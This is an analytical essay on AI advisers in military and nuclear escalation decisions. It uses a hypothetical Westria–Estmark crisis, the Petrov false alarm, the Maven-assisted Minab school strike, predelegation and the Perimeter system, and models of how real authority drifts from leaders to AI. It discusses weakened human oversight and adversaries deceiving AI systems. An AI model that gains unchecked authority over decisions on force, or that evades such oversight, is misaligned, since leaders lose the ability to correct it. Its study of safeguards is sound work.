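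Westria and Estmark are neighbours, so their missiles would arrive much sooner. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 American military rulebook that prioritised speed in regional warning, where missile flights are short, and allowed more false reports. In peacetime, an operator must take two actions to release a report, but a site commander can reduce that to one in a crisis. Newer rules may have replaced these. If Westria had similar rules, its adviser would have to work with the least reliable warnings when a mistake would be most dangerous.

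### What Petrov knew

In 1983, Soviet warning equipment falsely showed several American intercontinental missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, suspected a malfunction. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, write that Petrov doubted the warning because the number of missiles was suspiciously low and the early-warning radars had not picked them up. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction rather than an attack. Petrov's job was to decide what to tell superiors, not whether to launch.

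An AI adviser might have helped interpret the missing radar signal. Radars detect a missile later than satellites do, so the lack of a radar signal means little at first. Software could have calculated when each missile should appear on radar and pointed out that none had. It could also have compared the suspected launches with the heat signatures of real ones, or checked for signs of a faulty sensor. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes these last two uses of AI. But a system given only the satellite data might well have repeated the satellite's error with more confidence.

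Petrov's other reason would have been harder to automate. He believed the United States would not start a nuclear war with only a handful of missiles. An AI could learn that belief from military writing, but there is no record of real nuclear exchanges to test it against. The belief may also be less reliable today. Chambers and colleagues worry about limited nuclear strikes in regional wars and about an attack aimed only at national leaders. A real attack on a capital with a few missiles would look much like Petrov's false alarm.

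Petrov's judgement in 1983 was impressive because it depended on evidence that would have been different in a full-scale attack. An adviser that always recommended holding fire would also have been right, so the case is weak evidence for caution in general, although it is sometimes used to argue for it.

An officer trained to trust such an adviser would probably have doubted it less readily if it had been right for years, since people check a consistently accurate system less. Depp and Scharre also think it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly notice when it fails. Training could still teach the two checks that Petrov made, so that they would not depend on one officer's temperament.

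The wording of the advice would matter too. Depp and Scharre give the example of software that detects a missile taking on fuel. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more evidence, whereas "preparing to launch" presents a conclusion as if it were an observation. In Petrov's case, "several heat sources, no radar track" would have invited more doubt than "attack, high confidence".

### A thousand targets in a day

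The clearest recent example of AI speeding up military decisions comes from conventional war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's software, combines intelligence from many sources. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

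One of the places hit that day was a primary school in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's count of 157 deaths, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175. At least 123 of the dead were children. Two officials told The Intercept that a preliminary American military inquiry had found that American forces carried out the strike.

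The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall between the two by 2016, and that the school had its own website. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. One American analyst also appears to have identified the building as a school before the war, according to an official cited in the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026), but this information did not prevent the strike.

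*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, speaking to Bloomberg, blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates their account, since AI was one of several causes they named.

The AI's contribution is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly, according to The New York Times (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. These statements could all be true, since software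 can recommend a building because its data are ten years old, and an officer can approve the recommendation without learning that the data are old. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A system that compared each target with recent images and public websites might have found the school, but one that checked old entries against the same database would have missed it.

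### What that pace leaves for review

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received much more review time than that, because many people can review targets at once and planners had been developing possible targets in Iran for years. But officials added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

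Spending half an hour rechecking each of 1,000 targets would take 500 working hours, or about 63 people for one eight-hour shift. A military able to strike that many targets can probably find 63 reviewers, so the pace did not make careful review impossible. But commanders had to arrange the review in advance, and staff cuts would have made that harder. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval may not amount to control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

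Choosing targets is only partly comparable to deciding whether to escalate. The American and Israeli governments had already decided to go to war when officers approved the targets in Iran, and the officers were handling a long list of similar cases. Westria's president faces one decision with far larger consequences and can spend several days on it. Even without a computer rapidly making a thousand recommendations, a single outdated report about Estmark's fleet could be enough to lead the president to the wrong decision.

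Both situations depend on earlier work. A president who spends an hour questioning the adviser's reasoning may never ask how old its map is. Time for leaders to deliberate therefore can't replace time for analysts to check the earlier work, and a government could carefully protect the first and still lose the second.

### Whether AI gives leaders more time

AI can leave more time to decide by sorting information sooner. Agahi describes software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Chambers and colleagues recommend better displays so that a president can grasp a crisis more quickly. But they note that because the missiles' flight time is fixed, even perfect detection would gain only seconds or minutes. They expect more from noticing an enemy's preparations earlier and from working out faster what a first nuclear strike had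 done.

AI can save officials time in sorting information, but they may spend that time checking the AI. Chivvis and Kavanagh note that AI systems produce more information as well as organising it, and officials have to weigh and authenticate what the systems add. Experts at their workshop on a blockade of Taiwan also considered a fake video of the island's president under arrest. Even after officials had identified it as false, public anger could have made it hard for them to wait. Officials who have trained with a system would spend less time asking how it works.

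Even if an AI system does save time, the gain may not last if the other side speeds up too. Suppose Westria has 12 hours to answer each of Estmark's moves in the blockade and spends six sorting reports and six deliberating. An AI system cuts the sorting to two hours, which leaves ten for deliberation. If Estmark then uses its own AI to make a move every six hours, Westria has only four hours to deliberate, two fewer than before either side used AI.

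Two governments may both feel they have to decide faster, even if neither wants to, because each fears that the faster side will seize the advantage. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams asks what human control means once decisions are so fast that people must rely on AI to keep up. Chivvis and Kavanagh similarly expect that a group short of time will feel more pressure to accept an AI's recommendation.

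It is unclear how far such a race has gone. The Iran war shows that AI can support a very high rate of strikes, but it doesn't show two governments forcing each other to decide faster. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that adopting AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

Governments have also used automation to slow decisions down. The Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter in the 1980s to make retaliation possible if an American strike killed its leaders. If its sensors detected a nuclear attack and headquarters did not respond, the system would pass launch authority to a fairly junior officer. Depp and Scharre explain that Soviet leaders could wait with Perimeter in place, because they did not have to launch before they died. But the system also created a new way for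 an accident to end in nuclear war.

### An adviser that may only delay

A conflict-averse adviser's only power over orders could be to delay an escalatory one for a fixed time. It could never bring one forward. The strict form of the proposal rules this out, but the idea deserves a test, since a few minutes were enough to resolve the alarm on that March evening.

Suppose Westria's president orders a strike after a missile alert. The longer the adviser holds the order, the more false alarms officers can catch, but the more likely Westria is to lose its ability to respond if the attack is real. The table uses invented figures for both effects. A wrongful strike and a lost response each count as a loss of 1, and the last two columns give the expected loss for an alert that is 5% or 50% likely to be real.

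| Delay | False alarms exposed | Chance of losing the response | Loss if 5% likely | Loss if 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 10% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 10 minutes | 75% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 20 minutes | 94% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.53 |

For the doubtful alert, the longest delay is best, even though it always prevents Westria from responding to a real attack. For the alert that is as likely real as not, five minutes is best and 20 minutes is worse than no delay, so no fixed delay suits both alerts. An adviser that matched the delay to the evidence would do better, but only if it could judge how likely the attack was, and a system that could do that reliably could give the president its estimate instead.

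Estmark can also exploit a known delay. In the earlier example of a landing on the island, Westria's president would fight with probability 0.40, and Estmark stays at home only if it expects a probability of at least 0.25. Suppose Estmark can finish landing its troops during the delay, and that 40% of the time this persuades a president who would have fought to give up. The chance of a fight falls to 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, which is below 0.25, so deterrence fails. Estmark could measure the delay beforehand by sending boats towards the island and turning them back.

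A government may not be able to keep the delay secret for long. Chambers and colleagues see a significant risk that adversaries would find out if it privately gave up quick nuclear launches while staying vague in public.

Someone also has to define "escalatory". An armed convoy, for example, carries food to hungry people but might start a war. If the adviser may hold back the convoy but not an order to abandon the island, its power always pushes Westria towards concession. Delaying purely protective steps, such as moving ships out of a threatened port, could make an attack more tempting. A rule would have to list the orders the adviser may delay, and a crisis would soon produce one the list didn't cover.

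A pause that the president can cancel would avoid most of these problems. The system would ask for a second confirmation and show the strongest evidence that the alert is false, and the president could confirm at once. This would protect against haste but would not stop a president determined to fight. The American rule requiring two actions to release a missile report works similarly. It also shows the weakness of such a pause, because commanders may drop the second action in a crisis.

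### Fail-safe reviews and longer windows

Fail-safe reviews are regular, independent examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to minimise the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. AI may also affect a launch decision from outside the command system, through intelligence analysis or cyber operations. A review would therefore have to trace where AI has shaped the information that reaches a leader.

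Depp and Scharre suggest several questions for such a review, including how much of the underlying data a person must see and whether an officer may pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president without forming an independent judgement. Another is whether two AI systems with different algorithms and training data should have to agree, as two kinds of sensor must now. Reviewers could also run timed exercises and record how many minutes remain for questions after the AI's advice arrives. In the Minab case, checking the age of the target data would have been more useful than these questions or timed exercises. Governments would have to give reviewers enough access to find such faults, and then act on what they report.

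Other proposals would give the leader more time. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* lists reforms that Blair wanted, including changing the American posture of prompt launch and adding more people to the chain of command. De-alerting would lengthen the time for a decision by altering weapons so that crews need hours or days to make them ready.

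Chambers and colleagues reject de-alerting in present conditions. They argue that in a crisis both sides might race to make their weapons ready again, leaving the slower one a tempting target, and that crews might lose skill. They prefer rehearsals for senior advisers, a handbook of possible nuclear crises prepared in advance, and communications and forces that can survive an attack. Their case depends partly on their judgement that a massive American launch on a false alarm is extremely unlikely. They cite existing safeguards and the record of false alarms caught in time, but they don't put a number on the risk. A reader who thinks the risk is higher could accept their argument about a race to re-alert and still favour de-alerting, especially if Russia also de-alerted.

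Both sides of that dispute, as well as a government that wants an AI adviser, can favor forces that can survive a first strike. If Westria spreads its ships among several ports and keeps a second command post, its president can wait an hour after an alert and still be able to respond. People can use that hour to check the AI's advice, and the AI doesn't need any power over the president's orders to give them that time.

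## How advice turns into delegated authority

Even a president with hours to spare can stop checking the adviser's recommendations. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why this might be sensible. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal has formal authority and an agent makes recommendations. If the principal has found out what the options are worth, they pick the best one regardless of the recommendation. Otherwise, they accept the recommendation because an uninformed choice would probably be worse, which gives the agent real authority without formal authority.

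Suppose Westria's president signs every order but adopts the adviser's view whenever the president is uninformed. If *E* is the chance that the president is informed and *e* the chance that the adviser is, the adviser settles (1 − *E*) × *e* of the decisions that reach the president. With an adviser who is well informed about 90% of these decisions and a president who is informed about 60%, the adviser settles 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. If the president is informed about only 10%, the adviser's share rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, even though the rules are the same.

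The model also shows what might move a president from 60% to 10%. Principals check more when the stakes are high, and less when the agent is capable and wants much the same things as they do. In a simple version, where the burden of checking rises with the square of the effort, the president's best choice is *E* = 1 − *αe*, where *α* is the share of the best possible result that the president expects from the adviser's preferred course. With *e* at 0.9, a president who puts *α* at 0.44 checks enough to be informed 60% of the time. If years of good advice raise *α* to 1, the figure falls to 10%. Earned trust is therefore enough to produce the whole shift, without any mistake by the president.

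In Aghion and Tirole's model, a main benefit of giving employees the formal right to decide is initiative, since people work harder to learn about a decision when nobody can overrule them. An AI system does not need this incentive, so a government has one less reason to give up the formal right.

### Six routes

An adviser that draws up the list of options influences the decision before the president sees the list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from a research institute at the US National Defense University, similarly argues that ranking and framing narrow a person's judgement even though that person keeps the right to decide. Neither measures the effect. The closest evidence is the small test by Jensen and colleagues, in which models given a "none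 of the above" option often used it to propose a conditional deal. It shows that a fixed list can leave out a good option, although researchers, not an AI, had written that list.

Larger caseloads have a similar effect even if trust stays the same. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who oversees more matters gives each one less attention. With the numbers above and *α* at 0.44, a president who would be informed about 60% of decisions when overseeing one area would be informed about only 10% of decisions in each area when overseeing six. The reports about Lavender suggest that something like this happened to Israeli officers, though others dispute them. A president makes few decisions about force, so this pressure falls mainly on lower-ranking officials.

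A third route is the loss of people who could do the work without the machine. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this "deskilling" as a risk but do not measure it. In one documented case, designers removed a human role on purpose. According to Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, the Soviet plan for missile-warning satellites included a visual channel through which an operator would help judge what was happening. The designers later dropped the channel, arguing that highly qualified professionals had written the algorithm, while operators had less training and were subject to their emotions. An operator could still report separately that a warning looked wrong. The false alarm that Petrov doubted while on duty came from that satellite network.

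Removing human control can be the right choice. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches an F/A-18, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Engineers can judge the aircraft's computer by comparing thousands of launches. A decision to start a war is harder to judge because, as Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) note in *Integrators at war*, nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. An AI adviser on war can therefore build a reputation on much weaker evidence than engineers have for the aircraft's computer.

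That reputation could make disagreeing with the adviser politically dangerous. If Westria's president overrules it and the war goes badly, an inquiry will quote the advice, whereas a president who follows it and loses the island can blame the advice. This is conjecture, and leaders may also have a reason to keep some distance from the system. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks suggests in Erskine's collection that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

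Governments can also delegate authority in writing. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) objects to software that stops to ask for human input, because the pause slows the system and leaves the human few options. It proposes that commanders build their intent into the algorithm beforehand, so human choices guide every automated decision. The objection to hurried approval is sound. But if Westria's president orders in January that the escorts should fire "if the blockade becomes an attack", somebody or something has to judge in June whether it has become one. The order delegates that judgement, which may be the hardest part of the decision.

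The last route is competition. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, a paper for the research group Forethought, argues that once an adversary automates its forces, matching it "can become a forced move". This is still conjecture when applied to decisions to escalate. The two best-known Cold War cases of delegation offer it little support, because both governments kept their arrangements secret and neither seems to have copied the other. The two governments did share a weakness, since an attack could easily have killed either side's leaders or cut them off from their nuclear forces (Blair, 2014).

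### What Eisenhower handed over

American presidents dealt with that weakness by authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, a practice called predelegation. In late 1956 President Eisenhower allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In late 1959 he approved wider instructions to a few top commanders, including the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

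The commanders could act only when there was no time, or no way, to get a decision from the president or a successor, and their authority lasted only until they could reach the president. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the attacks that qualified, which included missiles fired at the United States from a submarine, an air attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

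Eisenhower edited the drafts himself to make accidental or reckless use less likely, and wanted only six or seven commanders to read them. Another National Security Archive page records that he also opposed letting those commanders pass the authority further down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without a president's approval. Even so, the text mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas, so if Warsaw Pact tanks had overrun West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war.

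### What Perimeter handed over

Accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system conflict. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed important details. By his account, the general staff switches the system on by sending part of the unlock codes to a radio station. If the station then loses contact with the general staff and its sensors detect nuclear explosions nearby, it forms a launch order automatically. Rockets broadcast the order by radio across the missile fields, and the missiles fire without any action by their crews. A small team at the station carries out only mechanical steps. In an exercise in November 1984, the Soviet military sent a launch order this way to a real missile, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

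In Wired magazine's account, quoted in Gizmodo's *Russia's Doomsday Machine Still Activated*, whoever is on duty in a bunker decides whether to launch, which is closer to Depp and Scharre's account. Ryabikhin cautions that official sources disclose almost nothing about how Perimeter works.

| Arrangement | Who received authority | What they could do | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's 1959 instructions | A few top American commanders | Order the use of nuclear weapons | A major attack, with the president out of reach or no time to ask |
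| Perimeter, according to Blair | An automatic system with a small crew | Send launch orders directly to missiles | System switched on, contact lost, nuclear explosions detected |
| Perimeter, according to Wired | Whoever was on duty in the bunker | Decide whether to launch | Nuclear attack detected and no response from headquarters |

In two of the three rows, a person still judges whether to launch. In Blair's account, the general staff makes its last judgement when it switches the system on, before it knows whether an attack will come.

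### The case for an American version

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster, stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed that the United States consider an AI-based system with responses decided in advance. An enemy could then gain nothing by striking Washington first, and automation might make the threat of retaliation somewhat more credible.

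One reply is that a president does not have to respond to an attack within minutes, since submarines on patrol would survive it. Another is that the United States already had a human equivalent in predelegation, which Blair described as the country's own version of the doomsday machine, with fewer gadgets and more people authorized to launch. Commanders could retaliate after the president's death, and they could also notice if something about a warning was odd.

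The risk of error is the strongest objection. RAND treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war. In January 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that even a human commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. A machine with a few sensors could make the same mistake, and nobody could correct it by explaining what had happened. Perimeter's secrecy also weakens the argument that it deters attack. According to the account Gizmodo quotes, nobody in the American government knew it existed.

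### Taking the power back

Declassified American records show that when John Kennedy took office in January 1961, his aide McGeorge Bundy warned that a subordinate commander who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own. Kennedy left Eisenhower's predelegation instructions in place, so they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis. After the crisis, McNamara concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest", yet in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions. Johnson did, on the understanding that it was "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

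By 1968, commanders had orders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). The orders applied regardless of which country had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. An early draft from February 1957 had limited any use to necessary weapons and military targets (The President and the Bomb, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*).

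In October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the predelegation orders. "This was dangerous," the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him. The next day Johnson narrowed the orders but did not revoke them. Commanders could now make a limited response against the country responsible for an attack, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Blair's research indicates that predelegation continued into the 1980s, and in 2012 it was still not public whether any of it remained in force. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was also still on duty.

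Presidents and their advisers saw the danger early but took nearly nine years to reduce it, even with a document they could amend. No document records a president's habit of agreeing with an AI adviser, and a successor could inherit the staff, the software and the habit without deciding to.

### How drift breaks the bargain

States were expected to accept a conflict-averse adviser because a human would still make the decision. In the landing example, Westria's president, deciding alone, would fight with probability 0.40, and Estmark does not land if it expects that probability to be at least 0.25. Suppose the adviser urges restraint in every decision it settles, and the president decides the rest as before.

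| Adviser | Share of decisions it settles | Chance that Westria fights | Value of landing to Estmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.40 | −6 |
| Urges restraint | 36% | 0.256 | −0.24 |
| Urges restraint | 81% | 0.076 | +6.96 |
| Urges force | 81% | 0.886 | −25.44 |

When the adviser's influence is 36%, it is just low enough for deterrence to hold. If it rises to 81% and Estmark has worked this out, Estmark will land, exploiting the state as it originally feared.

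Westria's government might respond by putting humans back in charge, but this could be slow if the experienced analysts have left and the remaining staff have never worked without the system. Keeping the system but replacing its model with a more aggressive one, as in the last row, would be quicker. Estmark would certainly keep its forces at home. However, the new model would determine just as many decisions as the old one, and if it also recommended force after false alarms, Westria would fight over nearly nine in ten of them. Although Westria adopted AI to avoid war, it would then be more dangerous than when its president decided alone.

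No government is known to have gone through this sequence, and the figures assume advisers that always give the same advice. The argument still gives supporters of restraint a reason to keep the adviser's real authority low, even while its advice is good, because whatever authority it gains will pass to the system that replaces it.

### A veto that can only prevent force

A veto over escalation is delegated authority, even though it looks like the most harmless power to give an AI because it could never start a war. The president would no longer decide whether Westria uses force, so a veto breaks the rule that a human has the final say.

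Nuclear states already accept vetoes between people. Ryabikhin explains that Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each have a briefcase for sending launch permission, and missile forces need the code from at least two of them. A veto would not always ruin deterrence, either. If Westria's system wrongly blocked only 5% of justified orders to fight, the chance of a fight would fall from 0.40 to 0.38.

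A veto does worse than advice when an adversary deceives the system. In the earlier case, troops dressed as fishermen fool the system 60% of the time. If the system only advises and the president follows it half the time, Westria fights with probability 0.40 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.28, and Estmark is still deterred. A veto has the same effect as a president who always follows the advice, so the probability falls to 0.16 and Estmark lands. A president with a pilot's report of rifles under the nets could overrule advice but not a veto. If a defence minister withheld a code instead, the president could argue with the minister, who would have to answer for it later.

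A veto can also shape policy without being used. Aghion and Tirole point out that agents may not make proposals they know will fail, so a count of overruled proposals understates the principal's power. Similarly, a president who knows which orders the AI would block may stop issuing them. After ten years, there might be no vetoes on record even though Westria's policy had become limited to what the system allows.

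A weaker power would keep more of the benefit. The AI could require a second named official to agree before an escalatory order goes out. People would then make both decisions, and the official could hear evidence that the system lacked. The president would give up some freedom to that official rather than to the AI.

### Handing decisions over on purpose

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than humans. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI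 at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

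Amodei's distinction between performing tasks and governing is reasonable, but an adviser on war can move gradually from one to the other. Estimating how long the island's food will last is a task. But if the president forms no independent view on whether to fight and accepts 81% of the system's recommendations, the system is doing a good part of the governing, even though nobody decided that it should.

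### Safeguards against drift

A low override rate is hard to interpret, so logging how often a leader overrules the adviser is not a sufficient safeguard. A president who examines every recommendation and rejects 5% would have the same override rate as one who examines only 10%, rejects half of those, and approves the rest unread. The log should therefore also record what the president thought before receiving the advice and which outside sources they consulted. Overrides can't show whether the system left out an option, because they cover only the recommendations the president received. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping readable records of how a system reached its output, which would let a reviewer check for such omissions.

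Expiry dates force officials to decide again whether to delegate authority. Under Eisenhower's instructions, a commander's authority in an emergency ended once he could reach the president, but the policy continued under three presidents. If the policy had expired at each inauguration, it would have ended unless Kennedy signed it after reading Bundy's warning. Renewal can also become a formality, as Johnson's 1964 approval suggests. A better rule would require officials to justify each delegated power again, and would assign someone who had not drafted it to argue against it.

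Exercises without the AI would test whether people can still do the work. Westria's staff could handle 20 mock crises a year with the system switched off, while outside experts judged whether they had understood each situation. If staff understood the situation in 12 exercises one year and in 5 a few years later, their chance of being informed would have fallen from 60% to 25%, and the adviser's share of decisions would have risen from 36% to about 68%. An estimate from 20 exercises would be rough, but it could reveal a problem that had not shown up in the override log. In Erskine's collection, Neil Renic proposes a related test, in which researchers use virtual reality to speed up a simulated decision until people can no longer reason about it or intervene.

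Aghion and Tirole show that adding supervisors does not necessarily increase supervision, because when several principals share the benefit of checking, each may leave the work to the others. In the simple version of their model, a single president is informed 60% of the time, but when two leaders share responsibility equally, the chance that at least one is informed is only 41%. This supports Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal to make one identifiable person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. A second official, such as the one who must agree to an escalatory order, should have a separate duty to check and be personally accountable for that duty.

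That official would also be a check on the commander, and leaders have little incentive to accept one. Torges compares military AI with nuclear command and finds three kinds of protection. The first two, authenticating orders and limiting how much of a force any one part can control, appeal to commanders because they protect the commander's own power from hackers and faulty systems. The third, requiring a second person's agreement or letting subordinates refuse unlawful orders, limits that power. It usually needs the commander's consent, and Torges expects commanders to resist. The problem becomes more serious as machines replace soldiers, because soldiers can question a reckless order, carry it out slowly or refuse it.

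On this reasoning, Westria's president might willingly accept exercises without the AI and expiry dates on the AI's powers, because both protect the president from the adviser. The president would be less willing to accept a log that exposes careless approval, or a colleague who can say no. One solution might be to pass such rules now but have them take effect after the next election, when they may constrain a different leader.
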